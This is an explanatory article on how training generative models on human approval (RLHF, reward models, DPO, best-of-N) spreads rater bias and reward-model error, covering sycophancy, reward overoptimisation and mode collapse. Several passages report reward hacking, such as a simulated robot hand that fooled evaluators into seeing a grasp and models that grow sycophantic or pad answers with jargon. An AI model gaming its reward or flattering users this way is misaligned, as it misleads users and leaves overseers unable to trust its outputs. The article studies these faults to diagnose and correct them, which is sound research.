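# How generative models trained on human approval learn to reproduce what people find appealing, including flaws

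## How human approval becomes a training signal

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or music after training on large collections of human work. The first stage of training yields a base model, which continues a text or fills in a picture in whatever way its data makes likely. Developers then turn the base model into a product through a series of steps called post-training. Many of these steps use an approval signal, which is a record of what people liked, such as a rating, a choice between two outputs, a thumbs-up or continued use. The best-known method that uses such a signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

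The method lets developers train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as wit or a kind tone. But people sometimes like features that do not improve a work, and the software that predicts what they will like also makes mistakes. Training can pass both kinds of fault on to the finished model.

### Collecting the choices

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert sent two chatbots of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem has tidy rhymes and describes endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other rhymes more loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither contains a mistake, so someone who has to pick the better one can only go by which they like more. Their click records which poem they chose, but not why.

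Developers gather such clicks in several ways. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on the subject, describes paid raters who talk with a model and mark which of two replies they prefer, ChatGPT users who receive two answers side by side, and thumbs-up buttons under single answers. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and log the one the user selects. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but training usually keeps only a "chosen" and a "rejected" output. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred one output to the other, so a bad poem can be chosen over another bad poem.

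Human approval is collected as comparisons rather than scores because people compare two things far more consistently than they score one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported this finding and scaled the approach up to modern neural networks. People still disagree a great deal when comparing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four passages of machine-written text. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time when picking the passage with the most positive sentiment.

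### Fitting the reward model

Developers can't ask a person about every output that a model produces during training, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how much people would approve. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns its prediction as a single number. It often starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces this number.

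The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Suppose the first goldfish poem has a reward of 1.2 and the second 0.7. The difference is 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that people choose the first poem about 62% of the time. A difference of zero would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to chess ratings, where the difference in two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Adding ten points to every poem's reward would not change any prediction, because the differences would stay the same.

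Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. The network's scores are poor at first. For each recorded choice, the computer calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to that choice. When the first poem scores 0.5 higher than the second, the penalty is about 0.47 if the rater chose the first poem and about 0.97 if the rater chose the second. The training procedure adjusts the network's settings slightly at each step to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs.

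This step discards a good deal of information. A 62% preference could mean that each reader wavers, or that 62 readers in 100 firmly prefer the tidy rhymes and the other 38 firmly prefer the loose ones. The formula gives the tidy poem the higher score, with the same gap in scores, in both cases.

Reward models can predict readers' preferences in creative writing fairly well. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and readers vote on the answers. On 2,480 pairs held out from training, the best of these models gave the higher score to the story with more votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general chatbot they tried as a judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) also trains and tests on this data.

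### Adjusting the generator

Before training the generator on human approval, most developers run supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example outputs, typically good answers that people wrote. This step uses no approval signal. The model moves towards the examples whether or not anyone would have picked them in a comparison, so a habit in a finished product may come from the examples rather than from ratings.

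Reinforcement learning comes next. The generator writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring poems more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over and over. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the training seeks the generator π that maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average score of the generator's outputs, and it pulls towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The second is a penalty for drift. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: take the outputs that the adjusted generator produces, ask how much more probable each has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the generator moves away. (In practice developers usually measure the drift from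 the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.)

The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger β means more optimisation pressure, or a stronger push towards high scores. Many papers, including Ziegler and colleagues', use β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in those papers means a weaker push.

In theory, the problem has an exact solution. The ideal generator multiplies each output's probability under the base model by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the base model would write two poems equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, the higher-reward poem becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at β = 4. A mild preference among raters can therefore strongly skew the output.

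The drift penalty matters because a reward model is trained only on the sort of text that raters have seen, and its scores mean little for text very different from that. Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the prose coherent and on topic. In a test with an automatic scorer for cheerfulness, they found that a weaker penalty raised scores but made the text less natural. With the penalty in place, 5,000 human choices were enough to change how a 2019 language model wrote. Raters preferred its new continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

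Best-of-N sampling produces high-scoring outputs without retraining the model. The system draws N outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. Like β, N controls how far outputs shift toward high scores. The best of 64 draws is, on average, above the 98th percentile of what the generator ordinarily produces. To check the reward model, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd-workers to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring stories. The workers' choices agreed with the reward model's ranking.

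A third route does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the exact solution above can run in reverse. If the ideal generator is the base model reweighted by reward, then the reward of an output must equal (1/β) times the logarithm of how much more probable the generator has made it, plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the constant cancels. What remains is a penalty that involves nothing but the generator, the reference model and the recorded choices:

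−log σ( (1/β) × [ log(π(A)/π_base(A)) − log(π(B)/π_base(B)) ] )

Here A is the chosen output, B the rejected one and σ the logistic function. Each training step makes chosen outputs more probable and rejected ones less, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. The method saves much engineering but still depends on the raters' choices. It assumes the same model of choice and has the same target, but the reward is now implicit in the generator's own probabilities.

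### Approval, engagement and quality

The click on a goldfish poem measures approval at the moment of judging, which can be brief. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors spent three to five seconds comparing an average pair of video clips.

Engagement is what readers do over time, such as asking for another poem, coming back the next day or keeping the subscription. It can differ from approval. A reader may admire a poem and never want a second, or spend an evening scrolling through pictures they would rate poorly one by one. Both count as approval signals if a developer trains on them, but they are evidence of different things.

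Each Reddit vote records a reader's judgment at one moment, but a story's vote total also depends on how long it has been posted and how many people opened it. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. A reward model they trained without this filter levelled off at 65% accuracy.

Judging quality by a stated standard means writing down the criteria first, as when an expert marks a story against a rubric. Fein and colleagues regard such marking as reliable but too expensive to collect at scale. Less expensive written standards exist, but they can be worse guides to quality than what people like. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people preferred summaries from a model trained on human choices to those from a model trained to raise its ROUGE score, an automatic measure of how closely a summary overlaps with a reference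 text.

But approval can also make a model look better than it is. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human judgments and produced what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to a crude rule that copies an article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They also warned that when the same pool of people both trains and tests a model, a good result shows that the model fits those people's judgments, but not that the judgments capture what anyone cares about.

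Training models for creative work relies on human approval because creative work has no single correct answer. Developers can reward correct code or arithmetic directly because a program can check it. But two writers given the same prompt can produce quite different stories that are equally good, and no program can determine which deserves the reward. People also find it much easier to recognise a good poem than to write one, so their choices are easier to collect than good examples. A program can check some parts of a creative task, though not its overall quality. Lambert gives the example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g.

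Fein and colleagues cite research in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poems and prose, which suggests that taste is not arbitrary. But when raters favour a feature that doesn't improve the work, developers have no independent score that would reveal the bias.

### Rater bias and reward-model error

A flaw can enter this pipeline through the people who judge outputs or through the reward model that predicts their judgments. Rater bias is a systematic preference for a feature that does not make the output better. Reward-model error occurs when the model gives a high score to a feature that raters do not prefer.

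OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Human evaluators watched video clips and chose the better attempt. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is an early example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. Because the evaluators themselves were fooled, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have scored the fake grasp highly. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

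The other kind of fault appeared in the video game Pong. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons made at the start of training, and the resulting player sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Human taste did not cause this fault, because the comparisons came from the game's own scoring and not from people.

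The two faults can look identical from the outside in language models, and telling them apart takes an experiment. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of chatbot answers that differed, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Four reward models scored about a hundred pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

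- **Lists (rater bias).** The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The same taste appears in the data that had trained these reward models: where one answer was a list and the other was not, annotators had picked the list 65.5% of the time.
- **Length (reward-model error).** The reward models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time. People preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

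With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, which is too small to explain the gap on length. Whether the preference for lists is a bias is more debatable, since readers may find lists easier to use.

The same feature can also fall under different headings in different cases. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs of Reddit stories, the longer story won 65% of the time, and a reward model trained on the unbalanced pairs strongly favoured length. In that case, the preference for length began with the readers, or at least with their votes.

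The two faults need different fixes. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their reward models extra training pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature was always the rejected one. For length, this brought the scores about 15 points closer to what people chose. For lists, where the reward models already matched people, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error, but an increase is what one would expect, because if a reward model already predicts its raters well, training it to favor lists less makes its predictions worse.

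## Theory: when optimising for approval makes a flaw more common

Rater bias and reward-model error both make some flawed outputs score higher than they should. How much more often the trained generator produces the flaw depends on how strongly training favours high scores and on which of the base model's outputs receive them. Shapira and colleagues worked this out for an ideal case, in which the reward model has learned from unlimited data and training reaches its exact optimum. They wrote about sycophancy, which means affirming a user's beliefs or actions when accuracy or sound judgment calls for correction. But the first half of their mathematics holds for any feature that an output either has or lacks, such as a stock ending in a story or a glossy finish on a picture.

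### The condition for a feature to spread

Let an output's weight be exp(β × reward), the factor by which ideal training multiplies its probability before rescaling. For a single prompt, let g equal 1 for outputs with the flaw and 0 for the rest. The central theorem is

share of flawed outputs after training − share before = Cov(g, weight) / average weight

Cov is the covariance across the base model's outputs, which is positive when flawed outputs tend to have above-average weights. The average weight is always positive, so the flaw becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. This can happen even if raters don't like the flaw itself. For example, if a cliché appears mostly in stories with good plots, and raters reward the plots, the cliché becomes more common.

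For a yes/no feature, the theorem implies that training multiplies the odds of a flawed output by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of the flawed outputs and m₀ is the average weight of the others.

Suppose 20% of a base model's stories end with a stock moral, which makes the odds 0.25. Suppose also that the moral adds 0.5 to a story's score, and that scores are otherwise distributed the same way in stories with and without it. When two stories differ only in the moral, raters pick the one with the moral 62% of the time. Everything the two groups share cancels out of m₁/m₀, so training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5β). At β = 1 the odds become 0.41, a share of 29%. The share rises to 65% at β = 4 and 93% at β = 8, although the raters' preference stays at 62%.

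| Share of stories with the moral in the base model | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 98% |

The bottom row illustrates what β means. If a generator initially produces the moral half the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 62%, the same rate at which raters choose it. At any higher β, the generator produces the moral more often than raters choose it.

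How often the base model shows the flaw before training also matters. A base model that never writes the moral will not start to, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that training has almost no sycophancy to amplify if the base model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes.

### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-N

When β is small, an output's weight is roughly 1 + β × reward, so only average rewards matter. The flaw becomes more common if flawed outputs have a higher average reward than the rest. This difference, the mean reward gap, is easy to estimate by scoring a batch of each kind and subtracting one average from the other.

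Under stronger optimisation, average scores can wrongly predict whether a flaw becomes more common, because the exponential function gives the highest scores disproportionate weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose every flawed output scores 1, while 99% of the unflawed outputs score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. The flawed outputs average 1 and the unflawed ones 0.03. If flawed outputs start at 20% of the total, their share rises to 36% at β = 1, then falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, as the rare high scorers come to dominate.

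The opposite reversal can also happen. If the rare high-scoring outputs are the ones with the flaw, light training makes the flaw rarer and heavy training makes it more common. A developer who checks for a flaw after light training can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about heavy training.

Best-of-N sampling follows the same pattern, except that an output's weight depends on its rank rather than its score. The weight is U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher than it does. The flaw becomes more common when flawed outputs have a higher average weight than the rest.

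Because best-of-N selection depends only on how the drafts rank, a tiny advantage in score can have a large effect. If only the presence of a moral affected a story's score, best-of-N would return a story with a moral whenever at least one of the N drafts had one. That happens 59% of the time with four drafts and 83% with eight, whether the advantage is 0.5 or 0.005. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, so a small advantage determines the choice less often.

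### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Only comparisons between an output with the flaw and one without it can create the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. In each pair, raters choose the flawed output with some probability p, which has log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs that the base model would produce. If raters chose the flawed output 62% of the time in every pair, the statistic would be about 0.5. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the statistic equals the mean reward gap, so its sign shows whether weak optimisation makes the flaw more common.

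The statistic can be negative even when raters prefer the flaw in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so very gentle optimisation makes agreement rarer. Stronger optimisation can reverse this, because a terrible score can only push an answer's weight down towards zero, while the other nine keep gaining weight. If all the corrections score alike, agreement becomes more common than it was before optimisation once β passes about 0.1.

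Real preferences may also not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. The bias statistic is +0.32, but the best-fitting rewards put the agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They also prove a limit on how far such a misfit can push the reward gap below the statistic. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted formula misses them by two percentage points on average, the gap can fall at most 0.22 below the statistic, so it would still be positive if the statistic were 0.5.

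With sycophancy, the bias favours whatever the user seems to believe. It can therefore be positive for prompts on both sides of a debate, so balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to shifts in the rater's own state, which are unrelated to the user's beliefs.

Experiments on human judges offer direct evidence that raters sometimes favour agreement over accuracy. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find agreement more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and pick the answer that matches it.

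The second reason suggests that models will become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers. They necessarily share their prompts' misconceptions, while an independent rater may not. Thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side choices inside a chatbot collect this kind of rating. The idea is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

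They did test whether public reward models favour agreement. They took their prompts from an existing collection built on trivia questions and common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user asks a question and adds a wrong guess. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat, then says "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure.

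For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128. The models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

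Next, the researchers separated the prompts where agreement had scored higher from the rest and ran best-of-N sampling on both groups with a different generator. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. The same generator was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

When the gap comes from a generator's own answers, the theorem nearly determines whether the flaw becomes more or less common. The test also found that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers held for another model's ordinary answers, which is useful to anyone who wants to screen a reward model before training.

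The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts also contain no error to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### A penalty on agreement

The same mathematics yields a correction. For prompts that contain a false belief, subtract an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees, where

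λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. For the stock moral, the formula gives λ = 0.5 at every β, which takes the moral's share back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the generators that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Since a separate λ for each prompt would be expensive and might not carry over to new prompts, they also derive a version with a single λ for all of them. They cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they did not try out their own version.

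Agreement is hard to detect reliably during training, because users often imply a belief without stating it and an answer can endorse the belief by leaving something out. If the detector misses some kinds of agreement, training will favour those kinds, and the penalty will have created a new form of reward hacking. In stories, a program might easily detect a stock moral, but staleness would be much harder to detect.

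### When the reward model is wrong

So far, the reward model has predicted raters' judgments correctly, or as nearly as the formula allows. Studying its errors requires raters' judgments on a huge number of outputs, and collecting that many from people is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a second reward model in place of human raters.

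This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. At every stage, they could measure both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

Predicted approval kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the gold score well:

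best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (The paper writes them as α and β, but its β is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at d = a/b. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then found that it still held for N up to 60,000.

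Predicted approval keeps rising because optimisation selects outputs for it. Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score falls. If the reward model's score is the sum of quality and independent error, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high scores delivers, on average, a fixed fraction of the gain in quality that the model predicts. With equal variances, that fraction is half. The outputs therefore improve less than predicted, but they don't get worse.

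Gao and colleagues think that the downturn comes mainly from outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation would then push answers past the point where extra words help. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments with the same setup, but they inferred this explanation from the shape of the curve and did not test it separately.

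A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the turn easy to follow. A base model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Share in the base model | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a check on typical outputs would make it look sound. Applying the exponential weights, average acceptability climbs from 0.74 in the base model to about 0.86 near β = 30, as the good output displaces the mediocre one. Then the rare output catches up. By β = 160, average acceptability is down to 0.65, and it heads towards 0.4 from there. The average reward rises the whole way. (The values of β are so large only because the good and bad outputs have nearly equal rewards.)

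Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance, and four passes over the same data were no better than one. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked after nearly the same amount of drift.

The drift penalty stopped training earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

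Their design measures only reward-model error. If the gold model itself overvalues lists, its score rises as lists become more common, and the plot shows no problem. When a flaw comes purely from rater bias, predicted and actual approval can both rise while the work gets worse. The absence of a downturn is therefore weak evidence that quality has not declined.

### Later work on the curve

True reward often rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a reward model's errors matter only when they favour some outputs over others. If the model overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on its scores does no harm. The paper also reviews an earlier analysis in which true reward could improve steadily, rise then fall, fall immediately, or fall then recover, depending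 on the conditions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly must lower the true reward. It also offers HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to select, and strategies of this kind beat ordinary best-of-N in its experiments.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on a legal task raised a model's reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. Accuracy began falling within the first 45 of 476 training steps. This is one run in one field, but short stories have no answer key that would reveal a similar decline.

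The size of the rarest errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied "heavy-tailed" errors, where enormous values are uncommon but not vanishingly so. With such errors, a generator can raise its average reward as high as one likes by very rarely producing vastly overrated outputs and leaving everything else unchanged. Its drift stays close to zero, so the drift penalty doesn't prevent this, and its outputs are no better than the base model's. When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, however, a weaker penalty leads to real improvement.

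The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Their scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to a bell curve, though one reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for text with extremely high scores. Using the best find 1% of the time would have added about 0.03 to the average reward and caused 13 nats of drift (nats are the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Picking the best of 60,000 outputs causes only about 10. But the researchers doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. The length example suggests why, since the same feature can signal quality in short answers and be padding in long ones.

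Training reward models on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

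The evidence for slow growth is strong, since formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fit far worse. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest reward model log M fits about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the drift a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less drift forgoes some improvement, while allowing more risks optimising for the reward model's mistakes. The same pattern held for best-of-N and exponential reweighting. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a generator.

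None of these results show which flaws to expect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests that reducing many human standards to one number loses most of them, and that those that remain tend to reward easily detected features, such as length, deferential formatting or high-contrast artefacts in images. On this account, those features are also easier to produce than real quality, so models learn them first during optimisation. This hypothesis connects known cases, but its terms are vague enough that it would be hard to disprove.

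### What the ideal case leaves out

The theorems assume that a generator can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that scored highly in wedding speeches could also appear in condolence letters, and the covariance for condolence letters would not predict it.

Real reward models also learn from limited data, and real training stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that both could change the effects they predict. The percentages in the worked example are best read as an illustration of how quickly a small preference can compound, not as forecasts for any product.

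Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, using the generator's latest outputs, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total drift over k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, if a and b stay the same from round to round. The new comparisons provide training data on the strange outputs that the reward model used to score wrongly. They don't reduce rater bias, because raters with the same taste will make the same choices again.

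The calculations also assume that someone has already labelled the feature a flaw. A fact-checker can often settle whether that label is right for sycophancy, but some readers may sincerely like a stock moral. The formulas work the same way whether the spread of that moral is a loss or an improvement.

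## Theory and tests: why approval-trained models favour the familiar

Some chatbots give almost the same joke every time someone asks for one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show five requests for a joke about coffee that all produce the same pun, about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model narrows to a few similar outputs even though many good ones are possible.

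Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable outputs when quality is equal, a tendency they call typicality bias. If they are right, training on human approval will make familiar outputs more common, as it does with any other rewarded feature.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows a model

The idea comes from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like things more because they have met them before. Research on processing fluency finds that people judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better written. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the same tendencies in data used to train chatbots, but did not run new psychology experiments.

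They measure familiarity by the log-probability of a text under the base model. A base model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so the texts to which it gives high probability tend to be conventional. Their assumption is that

reward = true usefulness + α × log π_base(output)

The number α measures how strongly raters favour typical text. At α = 0 they don't favour it at all.

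The ideal generator multiplies each output's base probability by exp(β × reward). The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(αβ × log π_base), which is the base probability raised to the power αβ. Together with the base probability that was already there, this gives

π(output) ∝ π_base(output)^γ × exp(β × true usefulness), where γ = 1 + αβ

(The paper uses the inverse β, so its formula reads γ = 1 + α/β.)

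When several outputs are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative shares. For example, if a base model tells four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and α = 0.5 and β = 4, then γ = 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which sum to 0.1, so the trained model tells the jokes 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. At γ = 10, it tells the most common joke 95% of the time. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the shares don't change, however strong the optimisation pressure.

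A rare joke can make up for this by being better. The most common joke is four times as likely as the rarest, which at α = 0.5 gives it a reward advantage of 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69. The rarest joke would have to be good enough to win two thirds of their comparisons on merit alone in order to win half of them.

### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

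More typical answers did tend to win. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct rival therefore has about a 59% chance of winning. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because it uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the test used the average per token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). For a 20-token joke, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.03 on the total, and for a 500-token story it is equivalent to about 0.001. Reaching γ = 3 would require a β of about 70 for the joke and 1,750 for the story.

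The measured preference could still have a sizeable effect. If one answer is one standard deviation more typical than another, training at β = 4 would multiply its odds against the other by about 4. The test is evidence of a push towards typical text, but it doesn't show that the push is strong enough to cause the collapse in the joke example.

Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness and organisation. A muddled sentence is unhelpful and also improbable under a base model, so part of α may simply reflect a preference for good writing.

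An experiment in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) shows how hard it is to make stories less predictable without making them worse. The researchers raised the sampling temperature of a small chatbot, Zephyr, which makes unlikely words more common. The new stories were less predictable than ordinary ones in 19 of 20 pairs. But when the two researchers read four of these pairs without knowing which story was which, they gave every ordinary story 5 out of 5 for coherence and gave the others 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the weaker stories, a map shows a river, but a moment later the river is missing from the map.

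They also read four pairs of ordinary stories that differed naturally in predictability. Across all eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story six times. The sample is tiny and the researchers were the raters, but such choices would show up as typicality bias in a fit like the one on HelpSteer, even if the raters only wanted stories that made sense.

It is also unclear how far the HelpSteer results apply to creative work. A correctness rating means little for a poem, and a conventional layout may help someone who wants instructions for fixing a tap. Readers of stories could value familiarity less, or more. Running the same fit on pairs of stories would be a better test, if someone had also rated the stories for quality.

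Zhang and colleagues also looked beyond HelpSteer, taking 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checking how often five base models gave the preferred output the higher probability. The rates ranged from 52% to 62%, compared with 50% by chance. However, these pairs were not matched on quality, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### Asking for several answers at once

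Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. If a collapsed model returns the most likely reply to any request, it will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes with a varied set, since that is the most likely reply.

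They tested this on about ten models, using 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs per prompt. Their automatic diversity score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the outputs for a prompt differ in meaning. In a separate study, crowd-workers rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
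|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Compared with asking for one output at a time, the method raised the automatic score by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. Asking for a plain list of five, with no mention of probabilities, achieved between 59% and 89% of that gain. In the human ratings, the plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement came from asking for probabilities.

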